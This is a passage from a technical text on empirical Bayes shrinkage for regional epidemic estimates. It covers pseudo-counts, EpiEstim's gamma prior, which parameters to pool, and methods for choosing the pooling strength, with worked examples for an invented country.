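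*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* explains why this works. The multiplier estimates, from all the measurements together, the local weight a Bayesian would use if the prior variance were known. A variant for four or more means shrinks toward their average instead of zero. Applied to the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each, it predicted their averages over the rest of the season with 28 per cent of the squared error of the raw averages. These were proportions, not normally distributed measurements, so the theorem did not strictly apply, but the effect depends little on the exact distribution.

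The guarantee applies to the total error, not to the error of each mean. In a simulation with ten means, one of them far from the rest, shrinkage reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the error for the outlying mean, from 1.08 to 2.04. Shrinkage could similarly worsen the estimate for a region where the disease really behaves differently.

The James–Stein formula also applies one multiplier to every measurement, which suits players with 45 attempts each better than regions of very different sizes. Holsbø and Perduca tried the version that shrinks toward the average on their simulated towns, treating all towns as equally noisy. Its total error was 0.00059, about halfway between the errors of the raw rates and the beta prior. They suspected that a version with unequal variances would do better. Government statisticians had long faced unequal sizes, because surveys designed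 to be accurate for a state have few respondents in each county. According to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012), their early estimators pulled each county's average toward the state average, a practice known as borrowing strength.

### Constants that only avoid zeros

Adding a constant to every count and adding a pseudo-count at the national rate both remove zeros, but they pull estimates toward different values. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives both methods for word frequencies. One formula divides the constant evenly among all words, so every word becomes equally likely as the constant grows. The other estimates the probability that one word follows another, and it divides the constant in proportion to how common each word is overall. The estimate for a rare pair of words therefore relies more on the second word's overall frequency. This second formula corresponds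 to the estimator (Y + M × θ0) / (E + M).

Laplace's rule and pseudo-counts at the national rate differ most for rare events. Region A had no deaths in 70 case-days. Laplace's rule gives a death rate of 1/72, or 0.014 per day, which is fourteen times the hypothetical national rate of 0.001. Pseudo-counts at the national rate give 0.0007. Laplace's estimate is so high because one of the two observations it adds is a death, and at the national rate a region would expect only one death in 1,000 case-days.

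Other constants serve only to make a calculation run and are not estimates of anything. The manual for EpiEstim, a program that estimates reproduction numbers, describes an option to reconstruct cases from before reporting began, which adds 0.5 to each day's cases before taking logarithms (Cori, 2024, *Estimate Time Varying Reproduction Numbers from Epidemic Curves*). For the same reason, *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves*, a study of Spain, replaced days without cases by 0.1 when calculating growth rates. The choice of constant hardly matters in a large country, but in a district with many days without cases, the growth rate will depend on whether each of those days counts as 0.5 cases or 0.1.

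### The prior inside EpiEstim

EpiEstim also contains a true pseudo-count estimator. Cori, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics*, introduced the method, and Nash, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data*, call the program widely used. It estimates R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects under current conditions, over a short window such as a week. Each day's new cases are Poisson, with a mean of R times that day's infectivity, the sum of all earlier cases weighted by how infectious people are after that many days. Infectivity thus takes the place of case-days. With a gamma prior of shape a and scale b (the inverse of the rate), the estimate is

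R = (a + new cases) / (1/b + total infectivity)

The web appendix to *A New Framework and Software* derives this in the same steps as for removals. The default prior has a mean and standard deviation of 5, so a is 1 and b is 5. The program therefore adds one case and 0.2 units of infectivity to every window. The appendix also works out how many real cases a window needs for a given precision. Reducing the standard deviation of R to 30 per cent of its mean takes at least 11 cases.

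The default mean of 5 is deliberately high and is not an average over regions. The manual explains that a high, uncertain prior ensures that any estimate below 1, which implies a shrinking epidemic, comes from strong evidence in the data. That is a sensible precaution for a health authority deciding whether to lift restrictions, but a poor way to stabilise estimates for small regions. If a region has a total infectivity of 0.5 in some week and no new cases, the program reports an R of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. *Real-time estimation of the epidemic reproduction number*, a review of how researchers use the program, warns of such overestimates when incidence is low. The prior has almost no effect when cases are plentiful, so *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* could keep the default for its series of combined weekly counts.

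The review also describes a modification by Turbé and colleagues, who used the result for one window as the prior for the next. This borrows strength from the region's own past. To borrow it from the rest of the country instead, a forecaster can set the prior mean to the national R and adjust the prior standard deviation. The pooling strength equals the mean divided by the square of the standard deviation, so the default settings give 5/25, or 0.2.

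A national prior with an invented mean R of 1.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.23 has a strength of 20 units of infectivity. For a region with five new cases and a total infectivity of 10, the raw R is 0.5. The default prior raises the estimate to 0.59, and the national prior raises it to 27/30, or 0.90. For the region with no new cases and an infectivity of 0.5, the default prior gives 1.4 and the national prior gives 1.07.

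## Which parameters to pool, and toward which average

The pseudo-count estimator pulls a region's rate toward a national rate, θ0. This helps only if the region's true rate is likely to be near θ0, which is more plausible for some parameters than for others. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to pool each parameter and, if so, toward which average.

### Biology, paperwork and behaviour

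The infectious period depends mainly on the virus and the immune system, and neither changes at a district boundary. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones gave this reason for using one γ everywhere. The removal rate that a health authority records varies more, because it also depends on how the authority closes cases. Reporting delays depend on laboratories and databases, so regions that send results through the same system should have similar delays.

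The share of infected people who die is comparable between regions only among people of the same age. Suppose the disease kills 0.1 per cent of infected people under 65 and 5 per cent of older ones in every region. A region where a tenth of infected people are over 65 will have an overall death share of 0.59 per cent, and a region where three tenths are over 65 will have 1.57 per cent. Pooling the overall share would pull both regions toward a middle value that is wrong for each, which pooling within age groups avoids.

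Unlike the recovery rate, the transmission rate β depends on how many people meet, what restrictions are in force and how far people follow them, all of which vary by place and week. Pulling β strongly toward the national average could hide the local outbreak that the forecast is meant to detect. But the ten-case district has only five new infections to estimate β from, so its raw β is about as noisy as its raw recovery rate. Its β needs some pooling too, either with a smaller M or toward an average of places more like it.

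*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) uses one distribution of reporting delays for the whole country but a separate epidemic curve (the number of cases on each day) for each region. A nowcast needs both to estimate how many cases have already occurred but have not yet reached the database. England had recorded 3,484 cases by the end of August 2022, most of them in London, and the other regions had too few to estimate their own delay distributions. The team assumed that the distribution was the same everywhere and estimated it from all the cases together. The model built each region's epidemic curve by adding a regional deviation to a national curve.

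In the regional results, cases grew faster and peaked earlier in London than in the rest of the country, which a single curve for England would have hidden. The team had so few cases elsewhere that they combined all the other regions into one. The combined curve had a flat peak, probably because its regions peaked at different times. The 95% intervals from their best national models contained 94% of the later counts, but they did not score the regional model separately. The case for sharing the delay therefore depends on how the reporting system worked, not on a measured gain in accuracy.

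### Rates and epidemic size

Some parameters are also much harder to estimate than others from the early part of an epidemic. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) worked out how the error in each parameter of an SIR model falls as an authority observes more infections and recoveries. Their estimators of β and γ are the raw rates. For both, the relative error (the squared error divided by the square of the true value) falls at least as fast as log(m)/m, where m is the total number of infections and recoveries observed, regardless of population size.

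The population size N is much harder to estimate. N is the effective population, which is the number of people in the region multiplied by the share of infections that the authority detects, and that share is usually unknown. N also affects the course of the epidemic only through S/N, the susceptible share, which hardly changes at the start. When 1 per cent of the effective population has been infected, doubling N would raise the rate of new infections by only 0.5 per cent.

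Baek and colleagues calculated that the k-th event adds roughly k²/N⁴ to the information about N, so m events together provide about m³/N⁴. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimator is at least the reciprocal of this information, about N⁴/m³. Dividing by N² gives a relative variance of about N²/m³, which stays large until m reaches about N to the power 2/3. For an effective population of one million, that is about 10,000 events. The calculation assumes that β and γ are known, so a forecaster who has to estimate them as well will do no better.

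Cases grow roughly exponentially at first, so the time needed to reach a given number of cases is proportional to its logarithm. The peak comes when a fixed fraction of N has been infected, so in large populations reaching N^(2/3) cases takes about two thirds as long as reaching the peak. The forecaster therefore doesn't have enough data to estimate N until the epidemic is at least about two thirds of the way to its peak.

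If the ten-case district detected half of its infections, its effective population would be 10,000 and it would need about 460 events to estimate N, but it had only nine in the week. This shortage hardly affects a two-week forecast, because the susceptible share barely changes in that time, but it makes the size of the wave impossible to forecast from the district's own data.

The finding that β and γ are easy to learn does not extend to a district with nine events. One step of the proof holds only from about 500 events, and the proof guarantees its error bound with probability at most 1 − 8/m, where m is the number of events. For nine events, that is 11 per cent. The rates are easy to learn in the sense that the number of events required does not grow with the population, but a small region still has to collect that many events or borrow them from other regions.

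The researchers tested the theory on weekly visits for flu-like illness in ten US regions from 2010 to 2019. They took γ from earlier research, estimated β and N from the data up to each week, and forecast the peak number of infected people. About half of the forecasts made two thirds of the way to the peak were wrong by more than 50 per cent, as were about 40 per cent of those made at the peak. When they fixed N at the value estimated from the complete season, almost 90 per cent of the forecasts made two thirds of the way to the peak were within 50 per cent of the true value. Forecasters could not have known that N in advance, but the comparison shows that most of the error came from N and little from β. It does not test γ, which the researchers did not estimate.

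In a US county-level forecaster for COVID-19, Baek and colleagues borrowed the effective population, N, from regions where the epidemic was further along. They first estimated N for regions whose daily infections had fallen below a set fraction of their earlier maximum, and modelled it as a share of the actual population that depends on features such as age, family size, poverty and chronic illness. They used this model to predict N for regions that had not yet peaked. They then held N fixed and estimated transmission for every region.

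The test of the two-stage method used data from March to May 2020 for parts of US states rather than counties. The forecasts predicted the number of infections by May 21 from data ending on progressively earlier dates. The two-stage method was much more accurate than estimating N from each region's own data for forecasts made long before May 21, and similarly accurate for those made close to it. A version that used values of N estimated from later data was accurate throughout. The comparison covered only regions that had peaked by May 21, so it does not show how well the method worked where the epidemic was slower. Borrowing N also assumes that regions hit early resemble regions hit late after accounting for the features.

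### Constant under-reporting

Baek and colleagues also proved that if an authority detects a constant share of infections, the recorded epidemic follows the same SIR equations with the same β and γ, but with N reduced to that share of the real population. This corrects the bias in β in the example where 30 per cent of a district was immune but the authority had recorded only half the infections. Using the full population of 20,000 gave a β of 0.084. Using the effective population of 10,000, of whom 3,000 are recorded as immune, gives a susceptible share of 70 per cent and the correct β of 0.102. To do this, the forecaster has to know the detected share, which is itself hard to estimate.

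Under-reporting reduces a region's recorded case-days, so the estimator moves its rate further toward the average. Suppose the ten-case district's 70 case-days and four removals were a quarter of the real totals, 280 and 16. The raw rate is 0.057 either way. With M at 200 and θ0 at 0.10, complete records would give a local weight of 0.58 and an estimate of 0.075, while the incomplete records give 0.26 and 0.089. The lower weight is right, since four removals are weaker evidence than sixteen however many patients went undetected. But the weight depends on how much a region tests as well as on the size of its outbreak.

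If the detected share changes over time, the result no longer holds. In the mpox outbreak, English health teams recorded a date of first symptoms for more than 90 per cent of cases before June, but for only about 50 per cent from mid-July, after the questionnaire became optional. A drop of that size over six weeks lowers the apparent daily growth rate by about 1.3 percentage points, which would cancel nearly all of the 1.4 per cent daily growth implied by the ten-case district's raw rates. As the recorded share fell, Overton and colleagues' model first overestimated and then underestimated the number of cases by symptom date.

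### Two ways to calculate the national rate

A national rate can be either total events divided by total case-days or the plain mean of the regional rates. In the running example's invented country, a large city accounts for two thirds of all case-days. The table leaves out the ten-case district.

| Region | Case-days | Removals | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 140,000 | 15,400 | 0.110 |
| Each of seven other regions | 10,000 | 800 | 0.080 |
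| Whole country | 210,000 | 21,000 | 0.100 |

Dividing total removals by total case-days gives an average rate of 0.100, which matches no region's rate and is closest to the city's. The plain mean of the eight regional rates is 0.084. With M at 200, the district's estimate is 0.089 when shrunk toward the first average and 0.077 when shrunk toward the second. If the district keeps its own transmission rate, its ten active cases fall to about eight in a fortnight under the first estimate and about nine under the second.

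The first figure is the rate for the average patient and the second is the rate for the average region. The national prior describes how rates vary from region to region, so in principle its centre should be the second figure. The two figures will be close if a region's rate is unrelated to its size. When they are far apart, as here, rates vary with size, perhaps because city hospitals discharge patients sooner. A small district then probably resembles the other small regions more than the city.

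The plain mean gives a region with one patient as much influence as the city. Suppose the country had a ninth region with a single active case. If that person stayed ill all week, the region's raw rate would be zero and the mean would fall to 0.074. If they recovered on the first day, the raw rate would be 1 and the mean would rise to 0.186, so one patient could more than double the national rate.

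A weighted mean avoids both problems. Under the gamma prior, a regional raw rate varies around the prior's centre with variance θ0/M + θ0/E, where the first term is real variation between regions and the second is sampling noise. The most precise average weights each region by the inverse of its variance, which is proportional to the local weight w = E/(E + M). With M at 200, the city and the seven other regions all have weights close to 1, and the region with one patient has a weight of at most 0.034. The national rate is then between 0.083 and 0.088 whatever happens to that patient. The weights depend on M, so a forecaster who estimates M from the data has to estimate it together with the national rate.

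The sections that follow keep 0.10 as the national rate so that their figures can be compared with the earlier ones.

### Leaving the region out

If a region's own events are part of the average it is pulled toward, they count twice. When the region supplies a share s of the average's case-days, the total weight on its own data rises from w to w + (1 − w) × s. This is negligible for the ten-case district in the national total, where s is about 0.03 per cent. It is also harmless for the city, which has so many case-days that its estimate barely moves from its own rate.

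Whether the average includes the district itself matters when the average comes from a small group. Suppose the district belongs to a province with 210 case-days and 14 removals in all, and a third of those case-days are the district's own. The forecaster pulls the district toward the provincial rate with M at 200. If the provincial rate includes the district, the district's data have 51 per cent of the influence on the estimate instead of 26, and the estimate is 0.064 instead of 0.068. Including the district also makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because the method treats the pseudo-counts as independent of the real ones.

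### Matching weeks and definitions

The average should cover the same weeks as the region's own data. In Mumbai, the recovery rate rose from about 0.033 to 0.083 during the first wave, so shrinking a district's estimate for the latest week toward an average over the whole wave would pull it toward an outdated rate. A longer national window would not add useful precision either, because a single week in the invented country has 21,000 removals, with a sampling error of about 0.7 per cent.

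Reporting changes can be harder to notice than medical ones. During the mpox outbreak, English laboratories added a day of processing on June 30 and later stopped processing tests on Sundays. Overton and colleagues learned this from the people who handled the data, and they shifted the dates in older records to match the new routine. For cases counted by swab date, this adjustment raised the coverage of their 95% intervals from 91 to 94 per cent and more than halved the bias. A combined score for accuracy and interval width improved only slightly.

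Regions can be at different stages of the epidemic even when their rates are estimated from the same weeks. If the capital has passed its peak while a district's cases are still climbing, the district's measured removal rate will be lower than the capital's, even if the disease runs the same course in both.

Differences in how recoveries are defined can cause larger errors. An average over Texas, which counted recoveries by a 14-day rule, and California and Florida, which did not track them, would mix figures that measure different things. If the district in the running example closed its files after 21 days, a recovery rate near 0.048 would be correct for its records, and shrinking it toward 0.10 would worsen the forecast of its recorded active cases.

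One solution is to average only over regions that use the same rule for counting recoveries. Another is to ignore the reported recoveries and apply one rule to every region's case counts, as Solanki and colleagues in effect did for the US states. That makes the regions comparable, but the resulting recovery rate only reflects the rule.

### Exchangeability

A common prior is justified if the regional rates are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the regions' names would not change the rates' joint probability distribution. In practice, this means that before looking at the counts, the forecaster has no reason to expect a higher rate in one region than in another, or to expect two particular regions to be especially alike. If this holds for many regions, the forecaster can treat their rates as independent draws from one distribution, the national prior.

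Regional rates can be exchangeable without being equal. The prior with θ0 at 0.10 and M at 200 allows rates from 0.061 to 0.148. Exchangeability assumes that the forecaster does not know in advance which regions are at the upper end. A forecaster who has only a list of regions and counts may reasonably treat the rates as exchangeable, but can no longer do so after learning that one region closes every case after 14 days.

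The condition also fails if rates depend on size, as they do in the invented country, because the forecaster would then expect the city to have the highest rate. It fails for transmission when only some regions are under lockdown, or when a more transmissible variant has reached only part of the country. It fails too if neighbouring regions tend to have similar transmission rates, because swapping the names of a northern and a southern region then changes the joint distribution.

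None of these failures rules out pooling. The forecaster can group the regions by whatever makes them different, or adjust for it, and then assume they are exchangeable within each group or after the adjustment. The grouping should come from outside knowledge, such as a list of reporting rules. Removing a small region from the pool because its raw rate looks odd defeats the purpose of pooling, which is to reduce the chance variation that often makes small regions' rates look odd.

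### Provinces, neighbours and similar places

The obvious alternative to the national average is a provincial one. Districts in the same province often share hospitals, restrictions and a reporting system, but a province has fewer events than the nation, so its rate is noisier. Suppose the other districts in the ten-case district's province have a total of 630 case-days and 44 removals, which gives a rate of 0.070 with a sampling error of about 15 per cent. The forecaster can first pull the province toward the nation and then pull the district toward the province. With M at 200 in both steps, the provincial rate becomes 0.077 and the district's estimate 0.072, compared with 0.089 when the forecaster pulls the district straight toward the nation. If the province had no cases, its estimated rate would equal the national rate, and the forecaster could still pull the district toward it.

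For transmission rates, a forecaster might prefer to shrink toward the average of neighbouring regions, since infections cross boundaries. But superspreading can cause the same error in neighbouring regions' estimates, and their average would then have the same error as the region's own rate.

*Small Area Estimation of Case Growths for Timely COVID-19 Outbreak Detection* (She, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the daily growth rate of cases in each US county by borrowing data from counties and days with similar features, whether or not the counties are close together. These features include social-distancing policies, vaccination coverage and an index of social vulnerability. The method starts with a crude estimate for each county-day, the change in the logarithm of cases from one day to the next. It then builds many decision trees, which repeatedly split past county-days by their features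 so that those with similar growth rates end up together. The final estimate for a county is a weighted average of the crude estimates from all the county-days, with the most weight on those that most often land in the same final group as the county's current day.

To test the estimates, the researchers projected each county's cases seven days ahead. The borrowing method's average absolute error had a median over time of 0.127, compared with 0.175 for the best method that used a county's own data with a fixed window. Choosing a separate window for each county by testing on past data also gave 0.175, and choosing one window for each group of counties with similar fixed characteristics, such as location, gave 0.173. The borrowing method's error was thus about 27 per cent lower than that of each alternative. It was more accurate only after April 2020, when there was enough data from other counties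 to borrow.

Features that change over time, such as the number of days since schools closed, contributed most to the accuracy, and geographical location contributed far less. An existing version of the technique that can't make proper use of changing features had an error of 0.204, worse than using each county's own last two days. Borrowing only from a county's own past was much less accurate than borrowing from other counties as well. For growth in cases, a county under similar restrictions at a similar time seems to be a better guide than a neighbouring county. The evidence on neighbours is inconclusive, though, because the grouped method used location only to choose a window and never averaged the growth rates of nearby counties.

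The researchers then applied the method to Colorado, where the state health department had opened 182 outbreak investigations. The state had picked the county with the largest rise in cases over the following week 33 times. The method picked that county 107 times when choosing the same number of counties on the same days. This comparison overstates what the method would have added, because the state also gave priority to places such as nursing homes and prisons.

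Early in an epidemic, the growth rate is β − γ, and transmission drives most of the week-to-week change, so these results apply mainly to transmission. They don't show that recovery rates need such an elaborate method.

The remaining option is to use a regression to predict a separate target for each region from its characteristics. The predicted rate replaces θ0, and the estimator is otherwise unchanged. Baek and colleagues used such a prediction for the effective population. The approach also suits the invented country well, where a regression on size would predict about 0.08 for a small district. Fitting the regression requires enough well-measured regions. With eight regions and five characteristics, the predictions would mostly reflect noise, and the plain average would be safer.

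### National results as regional priors in COVIDici

The French epidemic model COVIDici pooled its parameters to different degrees. *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* (Massey, Boennec and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team extended a national model of intensive-care demand to the country's 13 mainland regions (Corsica included) and its departments, refitting it daily during 2021. They fully pooled the basic reproduction number of the original strain and the delay from infection to intensive care, estimating each once for the whole country.

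Massey, Boennec and colleagues (2024) partly pooled the parameters that describe what happens to severely ill patients. These include the average length of a long stay in intensive care, the time from admission to death for other critical patients, and correction factors for the death share at each age. In their supplement, *Technical details for real-time forecasting of COVID-19 in France*, each regional prior is uniform from 10 per cent below the national estimate to 10 per cent above it.

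The model lets transmission vary between regions. It multiplies the national reproduction number by a regional factor that has a wide prior and changes from period to period. For the most recent three weeks, the team calculated this factor directly from the region's intensive-care admissions. This follows the division between biology and behaviour, although the team also allowed care to differ by region.

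The uniform priors keep each region's estimate within 10 per cent of the national one. If the national estimate of an intensive-care stay were 15 days, every region's estimate would have to fall between 13.5 and 16.5 days. If patients in one region stayed for 20 days, its estimate could not exceed 16.5, even with thousands of patients, whereas pseudo-counts lose their influence as a region's data accumulate. The limits are also the same for Corsica as for the Paris region, which has far more patients. They protect small regions from absurd estimates and are easy to explain, but the forecaster has to be confident that the true regional values lie within 10 per cent of the national estimate.

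Massey and colleagues compared the intensive-care occupancy forecasts that COVIDici issued between January and December 2021, for France and the 13 regions, with three statistical baselines: the last observed value carried forward, a regression on recent values, and a combination of two standard time-series methods. Two weeks ahead, COVIDici had a significantly lower median error than the last observed value in four of the 14 places, but a significantly higher one than the combined method in five. Four weeks ahead, no baseline was significantly better anywhere, and COVIDici beat at least one of them in seven places.

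That is a modest advantage, and the evidence for it is not strong. At the 90% confidence level used, about two of the 42 four-week comparisons would favour the model by chance. Ten did, but neighbouring regions had their waves at about the same time, so the ten results were not independent. The median also doesn't show the model's largest errors, which came near the peaks of waves. The model's intervals were far too narrow because they included uncertainty about the expected occupancy but not the random variation around it.

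Massey and colleagues compared the whole model with methods of a different kind. They did not run a version with unrestricted regional parameters or one with national values throughout, so it is unknown whether the national priors made the regional forecasts better or worse.

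## Choosing how strongly to pool

With a pooling strength M of 200 case-days, the ten-case district's estimate keeps 26 per cent of the gap between its raw rate and the national rate. With an M of 40, it would keep 64 per cent. The right M depends on how much the true rates differ between regions, which a forecaster must estimate from the data or judge from experience.

### What M measures

The gamma prior gives the true regional rates a variance of θ0/M. If τ² (tau squared) stands for this between-region variance, then

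M = θ0 / τ²

M is large when the true rates differ little, because the national rate is then a good guess for any region. The sampling variance of a raw rate is θ0/E, which equals τ² when E equals M, so M is the number of case-days a region needs before its raw rate becomes a better guide than the national rate. The table applies the formula to the invented district, with the national rate at 0.10.

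| Standard deviation of true rates (τ) | M | District's local weight (w) | District's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.64 | 0.073 |
| 0.03 | 111 | 0.39 | 0.083 |
| 0.0224 | 200 | 0.26 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.097 |

For a proportion with national value p0, the beta prior has variance p0(1 − p0)/(K + 1), where K is the pooling strength in people. Solving for K gives

K = p0(1 − p0) / τ² − 1

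Setting K to 100 when the national hospitalised share is 8 per cent means assuming that true regional shares have a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

People often find it easier to judge a relative spread, τ/θ0, than a variance. The number of pseudo-events, M × θ0, equals 1/(τ/θ0)², so 20 pseudo-removals correspond to true regional removal rates with a standard deviation of about 22 per cent of the national rate.

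*Exploratory disease mapping* (Berke, 2004) gives an example in which true rates differ widely between districts. Researchers examined 5,365 red foxes from 43 districts of Lower Saxony for a tapeworm. In Göttingen 84 of 157 foxes had it, and in Braunschweig one of 25. Smoothing moved Wolfsburg's rate, based on 22 foxes, from 27 to 23 per cent, and Göttingen's from 54 to 51 per cent. Those shifts imply a K of roughly nine foxes. Infection varied so much between districts that even a sample of 22 was a better guide to the local rate than the average.

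### Subtracting the sampling noise

The variance of raw rates is the between-region variance, τ², plus the variance from sampling noise. *Geostatistical analysis of disease data* (Goovaerts, 2005) sets out this relation for cancer death rates. The method of moments estimates τ² by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance. Estimating the prior from all the regions' data and then applying it to each region is called empirical Bayes.

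Suppose five regions each have 1,000 case-days and record 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 removals. Their raw rates range from 0.06 to 0.14, with a mean of 0.10.

observed variance = (0.04² + 0.02² + 0 + 0.02² + 0.04²) / 4 = 0.001

sampling noise = 0.10 / 1,000 = 0.0001

τ² = 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009

M = 0.10 / 0.0009 = 111

Each region's local weight is 1,000/1,111, or 0.90. The region with 60 removals therefore moves only from 0.060 to 0.064.

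Overdispersion changes this result a good deal. If recoveries reach the register in groups of four, so that φ is 4, the noise is 0.0004 and τ² falls to 0.0006. Each region's own rate is also noisier than the Poisson formula assumes, so the pooling strength becomes

M = φ × θ0 / τ² = 4 × 0.10 / 0.0006 = 667

The local weight drops to 0.60 and the lowest region's estimate rises to 0.076. The forecaster cannot estimate φ from the five totals, because extra variance between regions could come from batches or from real differences. The forecaster can separate the two using counts from several weeks in the same region, although any real change in the rate during those weeks will inflate the estimate of φ.

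The subtraction is less reliable when regions differ greatly in size. Adding a sixth region with ten case-days and three removals to the five would raise the plain variance enough to cut M from 111 to below 30. Goovaerts describes a method by Marshall that weights each region by its population when calculating the mean and variance, then subtracts the mean rate divided by the average population. With case-days as the weights, the sixth region lowers M only from 143 to 132. Marshall's formula gives 143 rather than 111 for the original five because it doesn't correct for estimating the mean from the same data.

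The weights also give the largest region the most influence. In the invented country with one city and seven smaller regions, Marshall's formula gives an M of about 510, but the gap between the city and the rest accounts for the entire spread, so this M does not measure how much the smaller regions differ from one another. A forecaster who groups regions by size should estimate τ² within each group.

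Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010), in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, warn that shrinkage can give erratic results when group averages differ significantly, and use the ratio of between-group to within-group variance as an indicator. The ratio is 10 for the five regions, so shrinkage will hardly change the estimates for regions of this size. The estimate for a much smaller region would still move toward an average that describes few of its neighbours well.

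### Marginal likelihood

A second method calculates how probable the observed counts are for each possible pair of θ0 and M, averaging over all the true rates that the prior allows. This probability is the marginal likelihood, and the forecaster chooses the pair that makes it largest. With a gamma prior and Poisson events, the averaged distribution is a negative binomial with

mean = θ0 × E

variance = θ0 × E × (1 + E/M)

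With a beta prior and binomial data, the marginal distribution of the count is beta-binomial, with variance n × p0 × (1 − p0) × (1 + (n − 1)/(K + 1)). Each region's E or n enters its variance, so the method allows for regions of unequal size without separate weights. Berke writes that Clayton and Kaldor introduced this approach for disease maps, and Marshall's estimates can serve as starting values for it.

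For the five regions, the marginal likelihood is highest at an M of about 135, but it is fairly flat. Every M from about 27 to 500 gives at least a seventh of the maximum likelihood, the usual criterion for a 95% interval. Across that range, the ten-case district's estimate runs from 0.069 to 0.095, so its ten active cases would fall to about seven in a fortnight at the low end and stay at about ten at the high end.

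With so few regions, even the choice of formula matters. Morris and Tang (2011) explain in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* that the pull toward the average is a curved function of the variance, so using even an unbiased estimate of the variance makes the pull too strong on average. The James–Stein formula corrects for this. For the five regions, it would pull each rate 5 per cent of the way to the average, compared with 10 per cent for the method of moments and about 12 per cent for maximum likelihood. The corresponding values of M are 53, 111 and 135.

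### When the estimated variance is zero

The observed variance is sometimes smaller than the expected noise, which makes the estimated τ² negative. Programs then set it to zero, so M becomes infinite and every region receives the national rate, even regions with thousands of case-days. Intervals that rely on this estimate also treat the regional rates as certain to be identical.

Small regions make this outcome likely. For regions of equal size, Morris and Tang give the probability of a negative estimate in terms of a chi-squared distribution. For five invented districts with 70 case-days each, whose true rates vary as much as an M of 200 implies, the estimate would be zero about 44 per cent of the time. With fifty such districts, it would be zero about 9 per cent of the time.

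The same thing happens in medical statistics, where researchers estimate how much a treatment's effect differs between trials. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) cites a finding that 57 per cent of such estimates in the Cochrane Collaboration's reviews were zero. Comparison with simulations suggested that many of these reviews had missed real differences between trials.

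Morris and Tang multiply the likelihood by the between-group variance before maximising it. The product is zero when the variance is zero, so the estimated variance is always positive. In their example, ten groups have a noise variance of 1, and their squared deviations from a known mean add up to 8, less than the 10 that noise alone would produce on average. Maximum likelihood estimates the between-group variance as zero, while the adjusted method estimates it as 0.64, which gives a local weight of 0.39.

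*A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* recommends a gentler penalty, which in effect multiplies the likelihood by the standard deviation instead. When the maximum likelihood estimate is zero, this penalty moves it to about one standard error above zero. In the ten-group example, the estimated variance would be 0.33 and the local weight 0.25.

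If the true variance were zero, both methods would pool too weakly and leave some noise in the estimates. A zero variance is unlikely for recovery rates, since authorities rarely close their cases in identical ways. The choice between the two methods matters most with few groups, and both converge on the maximum likelihood estimate as the number of groups grows.

### Giving M its own prior

A forecaster can treat M as another unknown with its own prior distribution instead of settling on one value. Fitting the model then gives a range of plausible values for M, and the regional estimates are averages over that range. Statisticians call this a fully Bayesian or full hierarchical model.

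The documentation for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, demonstrates this with the same 18 baseball players to whom Efron and Morris applied the James–Stein formula. A single parameter, κ (kappa), sets the pooling strength and corresponds to K in the beta prior for a share. The same few lines of code can model COVID-19 cases in US counties, with residents in place of at-bats.

The 80% interval for κ ran from 25 to 211, so a player's local weight could be anything from 0.64 down to 0.18. The documentation attributes this wide interval to having only 18 players with 45 attempts each. A second version of the model, with a normal distribution for the log odds of success, pulled the players' estimates closer together, to a range of 0.24 to 0.29 compared with 0.22 to 0.32 in the first version. Both versions used the same data, so the shape of the prior affected the amount of pooling.

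The prior on κ also matters when there are few regions. Stan's example uses a Pareto prior with a median of about 1.6 and a one-in-a-thousand chance that κ exceeds 100, which favours very weak pooling. Data from thousands of counties would outweigh this prior, but with eight regions it could leave estimates for small regions almost as noisy as they would be without pooling.

Jackson, Zapata-Diomedi and Woodcock (2023), in *Bayesian multistate modelling of incomplete chronic disease burden data*, set the prior on the between-area standard deviation of the log death rates in a way that non-statisticians can check. They guessed the ratio of death rates between a high-risk and a low-risk area, at the two ends of the middle 95 per cent of areas. Their guess was 5, with an upper limit of 50, and they searched for the gamma prior that matched both figures.

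This reasoning also gives a rough M when there are no data to estimate it from. A ratio of 5 corresponds to about 6 pseudo-events, or an M of 59 at a national rate of 0.10. The gamma prior with an M of 200 implies a ratio of 2.4. For recovery from a single infection under one reporting rule, the ratio of 2.4 seems more plausible.

Goovaerts notes that practitioners tend to prefer empirical Bayes because full Bayesian models need lengthy simulation and careful tuning. However, empirical Bayes ignores the uncertainty in M, which is large with five regions and small with several hundred. The fully Bayesian method is therefore most useful in countries with few regions.

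### National fit first, or one joint fit

Many forecasters will want to fit their model to the whole country first and use the result as a prior for each region. Using the national uncertainty as the spread of that prior can pool regions too strongly. The invented country has 21,000 removals in 210,000 case-days, so a Bayesian fit with a flat prior gives the national rate a gamma distribution with a shape of about 21,000 and a rate of 210,000. Using that distribution as the regional prior would set M at 210,000, and a region with 10,000 case-days and a raw rate of 0.080 would get an estimate of 0.099, almost the national rate of 0.100. M has to reflect how far regions lie from the national average, not how precisely the forecaster knows that average, so the forecaster should keep the national mean and widen the distribution to match τ².

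Jackson and colleagues compared models with and without pooling for estimating death rates in England among people with each of several chronic diseases, such as heart disease and dementia, by age, sex and area. Published figures give deaths in the whole population, new cases and the number of people living with each disease, but not the death rate among patients. The team inferred that rate using a three-state model in which people move from healthy to ill and from ill to dead, with recovery possible for cancers.

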